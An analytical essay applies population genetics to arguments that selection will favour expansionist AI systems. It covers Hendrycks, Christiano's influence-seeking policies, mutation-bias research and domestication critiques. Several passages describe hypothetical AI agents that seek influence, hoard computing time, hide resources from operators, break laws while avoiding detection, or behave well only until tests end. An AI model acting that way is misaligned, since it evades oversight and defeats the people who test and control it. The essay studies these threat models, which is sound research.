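A good reply to some of this is that developers don't have to wait for a less altruistic agent to turn up by chance. A firm that keeps losing business to unscrupulous rivals can deliberately weaken its own agents' constraints, and Hendrycks expects competition to tempt developers to do this. If people can see that expansion succeeds, they will build more expansionist agents, so an argument that relies on this needs to assume much less about how common such agents are at the start. The reply is strongest for traits that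 developers can see and choose, such as a willingness to take legal risks, and much weaker for a disposition that an agent conceals. Developers may copy that agent without knowing about the disposition, but they can't set out to build more agents that have it, so how often it first appears still depends on training.

### Influence-seeking policies

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes machine learning as trying out enormous numbers of policies, refining them and keeping those that perform well. He argues that once training reaches policies that understand the world well enough, some of them may seek influence. Those policies will also perform well in training, because good performance is a way to gain influence. After deployment they will tend to expand their influence, and they can come to dominate a large system unless competition or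 a deliberate effort to suppress them holds them back.

Christiano writes that he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies rather than ones that just pursue the intended goal. He worries because a wide variety of goals could lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrower target, so one might expect influence-seeking to be "more common in the broader landscape of 'possible cognitive policies'".

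Though tentatively worded, this step of the selection argument relies on counting possible policies, much as power-seeking theorems do. It is open to the same objection, because influence-seeking policies could make up most of the possible policies but very few of those that training reaches.

Christiano gives one reason for reassurance. Training gradually modifies policies that already work, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing while it is still too unsophisticated to gain anything in training by seeking influence. But he adds that if a more sophisticated system still has an imperfect idea of its goal, making it slightly more influence-seeking could improve its performance as much as giving it a slightly better idea of the goal. These points seem more useful than the count because they concern the order in which training encounters policies.

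The proportion of influence-seeking policies matters a great deal at this stage, because Christiano claims only that they perform well in training, not that they perform better than policies that straightforwardly do the task. Suppose all the policies that training finds perform equally well, and it keeps the same fraction of each kind. If it finds three influence-seeking policies for every straightforward one, three quarters of the policies it keeps will be influence-seeking. If it finds one for every thousand straightforward ones, only about one in a thousand will be. Selection for influence starts only once the systems can gain some.

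Christiano considers it very plausible that developers would encounter influence-seeking by default, and possible, though less likely, that they would get it almost every time even if they tried hard to avoid it. He offers no measurements for either judgement. In his closing warning, he supposes that powerful machine learning "routinely" introduces influence-seekers and that people are unable to select against them. "Routinely" is a claim about how often influence-seekers arise, which is much stronger than the claim that they can arise at all. One participant in the online discussion of the essay assumes less, saying that systems that try to increase their power and numbers will tend to succeed if people produce them, even by accident, and fail to weed them out. This version requires the first few influence-seekers to survive long enough to spread, but it allows influence-seeking to be rare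 among possible policies.

Another participant doubts that influence-seekers would perform well in training. In a well-known experiment, an AI system playing a boat-racing game circled to collect points and never finished the race. The participant asks why, if seeking influence led to good performance, the system didn't finish the race to win its designers' trust. One answer is that the system knew nothing about its designers. The participant replies that knowing about them wouldn't have helped, since impressing people outside the game earns no points inside it. This reply is convincing for a system that only plans moves within a game, but less so for an agent that works with the people who decide what happens to it next.

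### Accepting one premise and denying the other

Both arguments combine a *variation premise* with a *fitness premise*. The variation premise is that AI development produces expansionist variants often enough to matter, that later systems inherit the expansionist disposition, and that these variants have no faults that cancel its advantage. The fitness premise is that the disposition itself helps systems spread in the environment they face.

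Different parties may control which AI variants arise and how fit those variants are. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026), people control fitness by deciding which systems get computing power, while the programs determine which successors arise.

*Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* denies only the variation premise. It describes forms of selection as routine in AI but says that "heritable variation is not naturally present in modern AI systems", because many models are single entities that cannot generate variants of themselves. That may be right about a model left alone, but it leaves out the differences people introduce when they fine-tune a model or reword its instructions. The "don't get caught" example needs only those differences.

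In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that language models lack the drives behind most fears about AI. Living things die unless they keep obtaining resources, so natural selection gave them drives to survive and compete. A language model produces text for other people and gets its goals from their prompts. If Heylighen is right, training will rarely produce a system that wants resources for itself. But a variant can be expansionist without such a drive. A prompt can tell an agent to capture as much of a market as it can, and if that prompt works, other firms may copy it.

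Expansionist variants could be common even if the fitness premise is false. If expansion brings neither advantage nor disadvantage, selection does not change their share, which could be large if half of all training runs produce them. A critic of the premise can deny only that these variants will become common after starting out rare.

The "more options" reasoning behind the side-constraints example is open to this kind of challenge. An agent that is free to break the law can do everything a law-abiding agent can and more, so a perfect decision-maker would lose nothing by having that freedom. But a real agent may misjudge its chances of getting caught. Other people also react to what an agent might do, and a customer may well pay more for an agent that cannot cheat.

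*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models how much such reactions matter. Each running AI system either spends a fraction c of its resources on a service that benefits people (aligned behaviour) or spends everything on its own replication (self-directed behaviour). A lineage is a group of systems that share a policy, and lineages differ in how often their members behave in the aligned way. The main theorem compares lineages with every frequency of aligned behaviour from 0 to 100 per cent and identifies which grows fastest in the long run. It thus assumes that a full range of variants exists and compares only their fitness.

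If people support both kinds of behaviour equally, the completely self-directed lineage grows fastest. Aligned systems pay for the service, while every lineage shares whatever benefits come from a more prosperous humanity. The result changes if people reward aligned systems in particular. Suppose they reward an aligned system with probability s and mistakenly reward a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, and that the reward adds a fraction B to what a self-directed system normally produces. Then a completely aligned lineage grows fastest whenever

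(2s − 1) × B ≥ c

If accuracy is 90 per cent and the service uses 10 per cent of an aligned system's resources, the reward must be at least 12.5 per cent.

Even without such rewards, some aligned behaviour can help a lineage grow by acting as insurance. A fault in shared software may disable the whole lineage at once, and people may prefer to restore the systems that served them. Suppose such failures happen in a fraction p of generations, people always restore aligned systems and never self-directed ones, and the lineage cannot restore itself. The fastest-growing lineage then behaves in the aligned way with frequency p/c, up to 100 per cent, where c is the fraction by which serving people reduces growth. If failures happen in 2 per cent of generations and c is again 10 per cent, that frequency is 20 per cent. With the same figures, the frequency falls to zero if the lineage can restore itself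 even a quarter as well as people can.

The variants are the same in all of these cases, and only their circumstances differ. Self-directed behaviour still wins under many of the conditions Lo and Zhao consider, and wins more easily as AI systems need less human help, so their results do not refute the fitness premise. But someone could accept everything Hendrycks says about variation and still reject his conclusion for a period in which people can tell the two kinds of behaviour apart and AI systems depend on people to recover from failures.

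## When the frequency of a variant changes the outcome of selection

Lo and Zhao compare lineages that all exist from the start, so how often each kind arises makes no difference in their model. Population genetics, which studies how the shares of different types change over generations, explains for which populations this simplification is harmless and for which it is badly misleading. If competing variants are already present in reasonable numbers, the fitter one usually wins, and its starting frequency mostly affects how long this takes. But if the variants have yet to arise, one that arises often can beat a fitter one that arises rarely.

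### Variants already present

Suppose a population contains ordinary and expansionist AI systems, and an expansionist system leaves on average 10 per cent more successors per generation. A generation is one round of copying and replacement. It might last a day for agents that a firm restarts every morning, or a year for models that a developer replaces annually. The odds of the expansionist variant are its share of the population divided by the share of everything else. Every generation multiplies those odds by the variant's relative fitness, w, which is 1.1 here:

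odds after t generations = starting odds × w^t

The variant makes up half the population when the odds reach 1, which takes ln(1 / starting odds) / ln(w) generations. That is about 145 generations from one in a million and about 72 from one in a thousand, so a thousandfold increase in starting frequency only halves the time.

Reweighting goals has a more direct effect. In the warehouse robot example, moving 90 per cent of the weight to goals that favour shutdown reversed the majority, and no later step in the theorem could restore it. Selection, by contrast, keeps changing each variant's share, so two forecasters whose estimates of how common expansionist systems are today differ by a factor of a thousand can still agree about which kind will end up most common.

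Arguing about the size of a variant's selective advantage would be more useful. With a 1 per cent advantage, a variant that starts at one in a million needs nearly 1,400 generations to reach half the population.

The starting frequency does strongly affect what the population will look like on a particular date. After 100 generations with a 10 per cent advantage, a variant that started at one in a thousand makes up 93 per cent of the population, and one that started at one in a million makes up 1.4 per cent. If a generation lasts a day, the second variant is about ten weeks behind the first, and either variant will have nearly taken over within a year. The delay grows to about 70 years if a generation lasts a year.

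These figures assume that the advantage never changes and that successors inherit the trait faithfully. But an advantage from taking spare computing power, for example, will probably shrink once most systems take it.

The frequency at which a variant arises also has a lasting effect when selection works against the variant. Suppose one in every thousand successors of ordinary systems is expansionist, and expansionist systems leave 10 per cent fewer successors than ordinary ones. Selection removes about a tenth of the expansionist share each generation, while new cases add 0.1 percentage points, so the two balance when the share is 1 per cent. *Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause* (Stoltzfus 2018) gives the general formula f = u/s, which holds when u is small compared with s. Here f is the variant's long-run share, u is the rate at which ordinary parents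 produce it, and s is its disadvantage. Halving the rate at which training produces expansionist systems would therefore halve their long-run share. Even someone who rejects the fitness premise and thinks expansion is a handicap still needs to know how often expansionist systems arise.

### Waiting for the first one

The odds formula has nothing to multiply until the variant exists. Suppose each training run has probability u of producing it, independently of the other runs. The chance that n runs all fail to produce it is (1 − u)^n, so the chance of getting at least one is

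1 − (1 − u)^n

If u is one in a million, as in the earlier example, the chance is about 0.1 per cent after a thousand runs and 99.995 per cent after ten million. It reaches 50 per cent after about 693,000 runs, or after about 693 if u is one in a thousand.

| | Frequency of one in a thousand | Frequency of one in a million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variant already present: generations to reach half the population, with a 10% advantage | 72 | 145 |
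| Variant yet to arise: runs needed for an even chance of at least one | 693 | 693,000 |

One arrival is often not enough, because a single copy may disappear through bad luck. Let π be the chance that the line founded by one copy never dies out, and suppose the copy leaves 1 + s successors on average. The line dies out only if every successor's line does. If the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of chance events, this gives

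1 − π = e^(−(1 + s)π)

For small s the solution is close to 2s, an approximation the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane gave in 1927. With an advantage of 10 per cent, the exact solution is about 18 per cent, so more than four in five such variants vanish despite their advantage. In a large population, a variant that survives this early stage normally takes over. Biologists call the takeover *fixation*, and π the fixation probability.

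Suppose a population of AI systems replaces itself with 1,000 new systems each generation, and each new system has a one-in-a-million chance, u, of being the new variant. The first variant whose line survives will take about 5,700 generations to appear, on average, and then about 72 more to reach half the population. Nearly all the time is spent waiting for that variant to appear, and this wait is inversely proportional to u.

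### The first to spread

In *supply-limited selection*, useful new variants are so rare that the first to appear and survive often spreads before a better one arises. Which variant spreads first therefore depends on both how often each arises and how fit it is.

The formula is easy to derive. Let N be the number of new systems per generation. Variant A arises N × u_A times per generation on average, and a fraction π_A of those arrivals go on to spread. Its successful arrivals therefore happen at a rate of N × u_A × π_A, and those of variant B at N × u_B × π_B. If both rates are far below one, hardly any generation contains two successes. In a generation that contains one, the odds that it belongs to A are the ratio of the two rates, and N cancels:

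odds that A spreads first = (u_A / u_B) × (π_A / π_B)

For small advantages, π is about 2s, so the second factor becomes the ratio of the advantages, s_A / s_B. Yampolsky and Stoltzfus (2001) used this version in *Bias in the Introduction of Variation as an Orienting Factor in Evolution*. Doubling how often a variant arises helps it exactly as much as doubling its chance of fixation.

Suppose a docile variant, which does its tasks well and requests nothing extra, has a 3 per cent advantage over the existing systems, and an expansionist variant has a 9 per cent advantage. If the docile variant arises 100 times as often, the odds that it spreads first are 100 × 3/9, or about 33 to 1.

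Suppose each generation has 1,000 new systems, and that one system in ten thousand is docile in this useful way and one in a million is expansionist. The first docile variant that survives then appears after about 170 generations on average, and the first expansionist one after about 5,600. The docile variant takes about 230 generations to grow from one copy to half the population. The chance that an expansionist variant that survives appears in that time is about 4 per cent.

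The expansionist variant may still win later. Once docile systems have taken over, it has an advantage over them of nearly 6 per cent (1.09 divided by 1.03), and an expansionist system that spreads successfully should appear after about another 8,600 generations. The docile variant's odds of 33 to 1 are therefore its odds of spreading first. They are also its odds of lasting victory only if its success removes the expansionist variant's advantage, or if something else changes the situation in the meantime.

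Stoltzfus quotes a biological example of the first possibility that King gave in 1971. The genetic code has six ways to specify the amino acid serine and only one to specify methionine. If either would improve a protein at some position, serine is roughly six times as likely to become fixed there, and once it has, changing to methionine may no longer be an improvement. Similarly, an expansionist agent may do well because it requests enough extra computing time to get round a badly designed scheduler. If a docile agent that fixes the scheduler spreads first, requesting extra time gains nothing.

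Stoltzfus also simulated proteins that improve through many successive mutations. If every series of improvements leads to the same best protein, a bias in which mutations arise changes only the path taken. But the bias can change where the population ends up if there are several local peaks, which are proteins that any single mutation would make worse. Firms that have built their software and contracts around docile agents may be on a similar peak, if switching would be profitable only after they had changed several things at once.

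### When new variants are abundant

The formula assumes that neither variant is present at the start, that the variants arrive independently at constant rates, and that one finishes spreading before the other starts to spread. The last assumption fails when new variants arrive often.

If the same docile and expansionist variants arise in a population with a million new systems per generation, each generation brings about 100 docile variants and one expansionist variant. The first expansionist line that survives should start within about six generations. The expansionist variant gains on the docile one by nearly 6 per cent a generation, so if it starts with one system against 1,000 docile ones, it draws level after about 122 generations. Each then makes up less than 4 per cent of the population, and the docile variant would have needed about 230 generations to reach half. The fitter expansionist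 variant wins, although the two variants arise in the same ratio as in the small population.

Stoltzfus compares the two situations to two kinds of restaurant. At a buffet with five apple pies and one cherry pie, a customer who prefers cherry takes the cherry pie regardless of the proportions. At a sushi conveyor, the customer accepts or rejects each dish as it passes. If five salmon dishes go by for every tuna dish, someone who prefers tuna may still eat mostly salmon, because the two are seldom side by side.

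When selection chooses among variants that are all present at once (the buffet), a bias in variation matters only if it leaves a variant out entirely. The selection argument then needs only that the expansionist variant has nonzero probability and that the population is large enough for such systems to actually appear. When variants arrive one at a time (the conveyor), the argument needs the whole distribution of variation, so disagreements about that distribution lead to disagreements about the conclusion, much as they do in the power-seeking theorems.

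### Simulations and experiments in biology

Yampolsky and Stoltzfus tested the formula on the simplest case, a population that starts with a single type, which can mutate into either of two better ones. In the version the 2018 chapter describes, one mutant has a 2 per cent advantage and the other 1 per cent, and the weaker one arises between 1 and 1,000 times as often. The formula predicts that if the weaker mutant arises B times as often, it will take over the population B/2 times as often as the stronger one. Hundreds of simulated runs at each setting agreed with this for populations of 100 and 1,000. Larger populations, up to a million, departed from the exact ratio, but the difference in how often the mutants arose still affected which one took over.

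Making selection stronger didn't help the fitter mutant more than the other. Stoltzfus varied the strength of selection over a 200-fold range in a population of 1,000, and the ratio of outcomes stayed flat, presumably because stronger selection helps both mutants to survive. But when both mutants were already present at the start, at a frequency of just 0.5 per cent, even a large bias in mutation made essentially no difference.

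In these simulations, the researchers set the rates at which mutants arise. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The Arrival of the Frequent*, studied a case where the rates come from the structure of RNA molecules. RNA is a chain built from four chemical letters that folds into a shape. Many different sequences fold into the same shape, and a small fraction of shapes accounts for most sequences. A random change of letter is therefore much more likely to produce some shapes than others.

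Schaper and Louis simulated mutating populations of RNA sequences and recorded how long each new shape took to appear. The median time was roughly inversely proportional to how often mutations of the existing sequences produced that shape. They estimated that these times differed by about ten orders of magnitude between the most and least accessible shapes, even in a fairly small system.

They then modeled competition between two shapes, both fitter than the population's original shape. The shape that arose more often was much more likely to take over, even when the other was much fitter. At higher mutation rates the rarer shape appeared more regularly, so its disadvantage was not absolute. But its fitness did not affect its chance of arising in the first place.

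In the RNA simulations, the number of sequences that fold into a shape is a fair first guide to how soon the shape appears, because mutations change the letters more or less at random. But some shapes with very many sequences could not arise by a single mutation from any sequence with the starting shape. A count over the whole space was therefore less reliable than a count of the sequences one mutation away, and Christiano's count of possible policies needs the same correction.

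Counting can still give good predictions. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* reports that picking sequences at random, with no selection, predicts remarkably well how often different RNA structures occur in nature. The over-represented forms also tend to be simple. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* cites evidence of this tendency in RNA, in a model of how proteins assemble and in a model of the gene network that controls cell division in yeast. The tendency resembles the simplicity prior over goals, but here people have compared the predictions with what actually arises.

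Cano, Rozhoňová and colleagues (2022), in *Mutation bias shapes the spectrum of adaptive substitutions*, looked for the effect in living organisms. They collected records of protein changes associated with adaptation: 713 in baker's yeast, 602 in the bacterium *E. coli* and 4,413 in the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. The yeast and *E. coli* changes came from laboratory evolution, and the tuberculosis changes from drug-resistant samples taken from patients. Separate studies had estimated how often each type of DNA mutation arises in each species.

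Cano and colleagues model the expected number of adaptive changes of a given type as proportional to that type's mutation rate raised to a power, β, after allowing for how often the relevant stretch of DNA occurs. Mutation rates have no influence if β is 0, while if β is 1, a type of mutation that arises twice as often accounts for twice as many adaptive changes. They estimated β at 1.05 for yeast, 0.98 for *E. coli* and 0.85 for tuberculosis. All three estimates are statistically compatible with 1 and incompatible with 0.

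β can be near 1 even if mutation rates don't explain most of what happened. The correlation between the model's predictions and the observed changes was 0.68 in yeast, 0.41 in *E. coli* and only 0.16 in tuberculosis, where only a few mutations confer resistance to any given drug. The tuberculosis estimate of β is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.31 to 1.37. Some of the recorded changes probably weren't adaptive and spread because they were on the same DNA as one that was. Cano and colleagues put that share at about 24 per cent in yeast and 13 per cent in *E. coli*. It would have to reach about 65 and 44 per cent, respectively, for the effect of mutation rates to lose statistical significance.

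The same researchers simulated increasing supplies of mutations and found that β fell from close to 1 when mutations were few towards 0 when they were very plentiful. A later review, *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* (Cano, Gitschlag and colleagues, 2023), places most of the fall in the range where population size multiplied by the mutation rate rises from 0.01 to 1. Frequency therefore has a partial influence on the outcome across about a hundredfold range of mutation supply.

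Correlations between mutation rates and outcomes could have some other cause, so experiments that alter the mutation rates are better evidence. The 2023 review describes one by Horton and colleagues, who used two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that had lost the ability to move. One strain adapted through the same mutation more than 95 per cent of the time, while the other used mutations in a variety of genes. The first strain had a mutational hotspot, a place in its DNA where that mutation arises unusually often. When the researchers removed the hotspot through DNA changes that did not affect the protein, the strain stopped relying on that mutation. When they built the hotspot into the other strain, that strain began to rely on mutation there.

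*Mutational hotspots lead to robust but suboptimal adaptive outcomes in certain environments* points out that a hotspot can also lead a population to a suboptimal solution, because quick access to one mutation can mask fitter alternatives.

Another experiment in the review, by MacLean and colleagues, is relevant to AI because the mutants' selective advantages were so large. They exposed 284 cultures of a related bacterium to the antibiotic rifampicin. They measured how often 11 of the resistant mutants arose, and the rates differed 30-fold. The resistant mutants' advantages ranged from 0.3 to 0.9, but their fixation probabilities ranged only from 0.45 to 0.83, because a variant with a very large advantage will probably survive anyway and can't gain much from a larger one. The two mutants that evolved most often had middling fitness.

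A population's supply of variants can also change. In *E. coli*, 54 per cent of single-letter DNA mutations are of a type called transitions, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025), in *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, made strains in which this share ranged from 2 to 97 per cent. According to the summary in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, strains that favoured the normally rare types of mutation had access to more beneficial ones, while strains that exaggerated the usual bias had up to ten times fewer. The likely reason is that evolution had already used up many of the beneficial mutations of the common type. If AI development works similarly, switching to a new training method could produce useful variants that the old method almost never produced, and measurements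 of the old method would not predict them.

### The dispute over mutation bias

Svensson and Berger (2019), however, found little support for mutation bias as an independent force in adaptation in *The Role of Mutation Bias in Adaptive Evolution*. They accept that it can interact with selection in small populations with little existing variation, but consider this entirely consistent with standard theory. They also argue that selection can shape the effects of mutations, which may make mutation appear to direct adaptation when selection is responsible.

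Stoltzfus (2019) replied within months in *Reactionary fringe meets mutation-biased adaptation. 1. The empirical case*, accusing them of misrepresenting the view that mutation and selection jointly influence the direction of evolution. Svensson returned to the subject in a 2022 commentary. Cano, Couce and colleagues answered it in *Misrepresenting biases in arrival*, objecting that the commentary places six unnecessary conditions on the effect, including small populations, weak selection and high mutation rates.

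Part of the dispute goes back to the 1930s, when Haldane and Ronald Fisher, two founders of population genetics, argued that mutation is too weak to steer evolution because mutation rates are tiny compared with selective advantages. In the formula f = u/s, f is the frequency of a harmful variant, u is the rate at which mutation produces it, and s is the strength of selection against it. If u is far smaller than s, the variant stays rare even if mutation keeps producing it. This is correct for a variant that selection opposes, but it doesn't apply to a race between two beneficial variants that don't exist yet. Cano, Couce and colleagues point out that selection acts only on variants that already exist, while mutation draws from all the possible ones.

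The replies make a convincing case that the effect exists, and the hotspot experiment is hard to explain in any other way. The replies are also right about small populations. The effect depends on the supply of new variants, which is population size multiplied by mutation rate, so a large population with rare mutations can be as short of new variants as a small one with common mutations.

Svensson and Berger's other condition, limited existing variation, is valid, and their opponents accept it. Cano and colleagues write in their 2023 review that when several beneficial variants are numerous enough to escape random loss, the fittest typically wins. Mutation may still have determined which variants competed.

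It is much less certain how often natural populations meet the condition. Stoltzfus and McCandlish (2017), in *Mutational Biases Influence Parallel Adaptation*, gathered cases where the same adaptive change happened more than once. The ten natural examples, which include butterflies that tolerate plant toxins and birds that live at high altitude, contained 132 transitions and 99 transversions, the other class of change. Without a bias in mutation, one would expect half as many transitions as transversions. The excess of transitions is good evidence that the effect also occurs outside the laboratory. But according to the review, only a tiny fraction of studies of adaptation identify the specific mutations responsible, and Stoltzfus is an author of both the replies and much of the evidence.

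### Which AI populations are short of new variants

None of these biologists discusses AI systems, so applying their results is an inference. A rough test is to estimate how many fitter rivals will arise and survive while one variant is taking over:

rivals per takeover = N × u × π × T

N is the number of independent chances per generation for a rival to arise, u is the probability that each chance produces one, π is the fraction of rivals that survive, and T is the number of generations the takeover lasts. If T is the time to reach half the population, the product NuπT is about 0.04 for the population with 1,000 new systems per generation and about 84 for the one with a million. A population is like the conveyor when this product is far below one and like the buffet when it is far above one.

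N is easy to overestimate for AI because copying a model's weights exactly creates no new chance of a mutation, whereas each division of a bacterium does. For a trait that arises in pretraining (the long first stage of training, usually on huge amounts of text), a million running copies of one model count as a single trial. Only a few organisations pretrain the largest models, so the number of independent lineages may be very small. Fine-tuning offers many more chances for a variant to arise, and instructions and memory offer still more, because they can differ in every deployment.

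The same AI population can therefore have many variants of one kind and few of another. Among thousands of firms that write their own instructions, several will probably try something like "don't get caught" in any given month. If that instruction works better, it hardly matters whether one firm in a hundred or one in a thousand thought of it. A tendency to hide resources from operators may never arise if it occurs in only one pretraining run in a million, but if it occurs in one in twenty, some leading model might have it within a few years. Only measurements of trained systems can narrow the range between those two rates.

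T depends on how variants spread. If a provider replaces the model behind millions of agents in an afternoon, a rival has almost no time to arise during the takeover, so rapid spread makes supply-limited selection more likely. But the deciding factor is the number of new trials before the takeover is complete, so supply may be abundant even in a quick takeover if developers test thousands of alternative instructions that same afternoon.

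Variants that spread fast often have large advantages, and large advantages weaken the connection between fitness and which variant spreads first, as they did for the antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Suppose a docile variant leaves two successors for every one that an existing system leaves, and an expansionist variant leaves four. The expansionist variant has three times the advantage, but its fixation probability is about 98 per cent, compared with about 80 per cent for the docile variant. If the docile variant arises 100 times as often, the odds that it spreads first are about 81 to 1, compared with 33 to 1 when both advantages were small.

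Two early mutations spread through Hintze's population of small language models, so it behaved somewhat like a supply-limited population. But the experiment was too short to show whether better mutations would have arisen later.

Barriers between populations also affect how much a variant's rarity matters. Suppose 340 firms of equal size each develop their own agents and never share them. If each firm's population is supply-limited and the odds are 33 to 1, the docile variant spreads first in about 330 firms and the expansionist one in about 10. If the firms then begin to buy and copy one another's agents, the expansionist variant starts at 3 per cent of a single large population. With its advantage of nearly 6 per cent over the docile variant, it makes up half of that population after about 62 generations. The expansionist variant's rarity protects most firms while they are separate, but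 only briefly delays its spread once they share agents.

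## What changes when people choose which variants to build and keep

Unlike bacteria, which do not choose their mutations, AI developers choose much of what they build. They then choose which of the results to release, improve or abandon. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, argues that because of these choices, selection need not make AI systems selfish. The argument relies mostly on people's control over what to keep. But people can only reject what they recognise, and if they fail to recognise expansionist systems, how often they build them matters again.

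### Selection with a breeder

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's three conditions, but argue that very different processes meet them. They describe the differences using *Darwinian spaces*, in which Godfrey-Smith placed evolving populations in a 2009 book. Each dimension is a feature that comes in degrees, such as how faithfully offspring copy their parents, how smoothly fitness changes as a trait changes, or how far success reflects an individual's own traits rather than accident. Populations with many small, faithfully inherited differences are paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution. Most computer viruses are marginal cases because, although some spread faster than others, they don't mutate.

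Boudry and Friederich treat how far intelligent agents direct the process as the most important dimension, and they use domestication as their model for AI. Biologists usually call an animal population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it escapes and regains that control. Dogs vary in temperament, pass their temperaments on and leave different numbers of puppies, so they meet Lewontin's conditions. Yet many breeds are meek, because people killed dogs that attacked them or stopped those dogs from breeding. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are in the same position as long as people decide which ones to develop and release.

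Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of natural selection. He argues that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, a minimal definition that also covers dog breeding. He then predicts selfishness and dominance, which they expect only from blind selection, where nobody chooses the survivors. In an appendix, Hendrycks sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection because he says it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether Lewontin's conditions hold, but they consider it crucial to whether the survivors will be selfish.

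This is a fair criticism of any argument that goes straight from Lewontin's conditions to selfish AI. But Hendrycks also argues more directly that a firm that tells its agent "don't get caught breaking the law" is a breeder, and he expects competition to make breeders prefer such agents. Anyone answering this has to say which variants breeders will keep under that pressure.

### Copying errors or design decisions

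Boudry and Friederich also complain that Hendrycks leaves the source of variation unclear. In living things, DNA copying makes about one error per 100,000 letters, and proofreading and repair reduce that rate at least a hundredfold. Computers make copying errors too, at a rate that depends on the equipment and even on cosmic rays. Boudry and Friederich say Hendrycks doesn't make clear whether the "mutations" of AI systems will be errors like these or changes that designers introduce deliberately, perhaps by trial and error, or whether they will mostly be small or large.

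Random errors arise whether or not anybody wants the result, but designers can build more of whatever they see succeeding, so a variant's initial rarity matters less when designers choose. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, prove something similar in a model of a population whose environment has changed. With selection alone, the population can take arbitrarily long to adapt if the best behaviour starts out rare. If individuals can also learn and pass on what they have learned, the time no longer depends on how common the best behaviour was at the start. Designers who study what sells could have the same effect, although the model doesn't include them.

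Boudry and Friederich expect AI systems to change in large leaps, because engineers partly understand their systems and can predict what a change will do. Aircraft design, for instance, advanced partly by trial and error and partly through knowledge of aerodynamics. A large leap can take firms from docile agents to a more profitable arrangement that no series of small improvements would reach. It can also break inheritance, since a system that engineers design from scratch need not share the dispositions of the one it replaces.

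Companies also borrow from one another, so an AI system can have traits from several lineages. A trait that rivals keep borrowing still spreads, although Boudry and Friederich say that such borrowing weakens natural selection. Borrowing can also separate traits that would otherwise be inherited together. A firm that reads how a competitor's agent plans its work and writes its own version gets the planning without any hidden tendency to hoard computing power, but one that obtains the competitor's weights and fine-tunes them may get both.

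Boudry and Friederich don't estimate how often expansionist variants arise either. Like Thorstad, who complains that power-seeking theorems ignore designers, they identify a gap that only evidence about what designers produce can fill.

### Two ways to steer

People can influence both which variants arise and which ones they keep. A company that doesn't want its coding agents to hoard computing time could train them with a reward that drops for every hour an agent requests but doesn't use. Fewer of the agents it trains should then hoard. Alternatively, it could leave the training unchanged, train ten agents and release the one that requests the least time.

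Boudry and Friederich consider the second kind of steering, choosing which variants to keep, more consequential. They argue that intelligent selectors have a decisive effect on which traits succeed, even if variation is random. Dog breeding supports their argument, since breeders produced meek dogs long before anyone could direct a mutation. But breeders could see whether a dog bit people, while a test of an AI system may miss the trait it is meant to detect.

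If all ordinary candidates pass a test, and a fraction m of expansionist ones slip through, then

odds of expansionist systems after the test = odds before the test × m

| Expansionist share before the test | Share afterwards, if 1 in 10 slip through | Share afterwards, if 1 in 100 slip through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 0.10% | 0.01% |

Making expansionist systems ten times rarer in training helps about as much as making them ten times less likely to pass the test, so neither approach matters more in general. Their frequency in training hardly matters if the test is perfect, as long as some candidates pass, but it is the only thing that matters if the test is useless.

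Repeated tests help a great deal if each one catches different systems. If three independent tests each let through 1 in 10, together they let through 1 in 1,000. But if the same systems pass every time, the second and third tests catch no more of them.

### Dispositions that tests do not reveal

Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters." Three later critics, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, think this limit is more serious for AI than for livestock. The abstract of their 2026 paper, *Evolvable AI: Threats of a New Major Transition in Evolution*, appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. It defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. It separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people set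 the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. This is close to the distinction between domesticated and feral, but the three think that breeding can go wrong as well.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that breeders of increasingly complex systems can only test behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to rule out. An agent that fails disastrously in one task out of 100,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of completing 10,000 test tasks without such a failure. Over ten million tasks after release, it would fail this way about 100 times.

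They also object that farmers breed animals for traits such as milk or fur, which have little to do with whether people can control the animal. Developers, they argue, select AI systems for cognitive ability, the advantage that has let people control animals. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess programs have far outstripped human players without becoming any harder to control. (The essay also appeared in Quillette in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*.) Chess programs show that ability can grow without a desire for dominance, but they are weaker evidence about agents that handle money and write software, because a chess program can't gain anything by acting outside the game.

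Boudry and Friederich concede that the opacity of modern AI makes it harder to domesticate. They compare AI developers to breeders before modern genetics, who didn't know how inheritance worked and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes. But they deny that opacity makes selection favour selfishness, and they are right that developers can miss a trait without selecting for it. A hidden disposition that affects neither test results nor sales will usually stay about as common as training makes it.

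### Systems that hide their aims

A system that understands how people test it might behave well only until the tests are over. Boudry and Friederich agree that such a system, if selfish, would probably try to subvert its own domestication. But an agent that hides selfish aims must already have them, and selection was supposed to explain where the selfishness came from, so they say the argument threatens to become circular. They add that a truly Darwinian version would need many generations of AI systems, each slightly more selfish than the last, without designers managing to select against the trait, and they know of no compelling reason to expect this.

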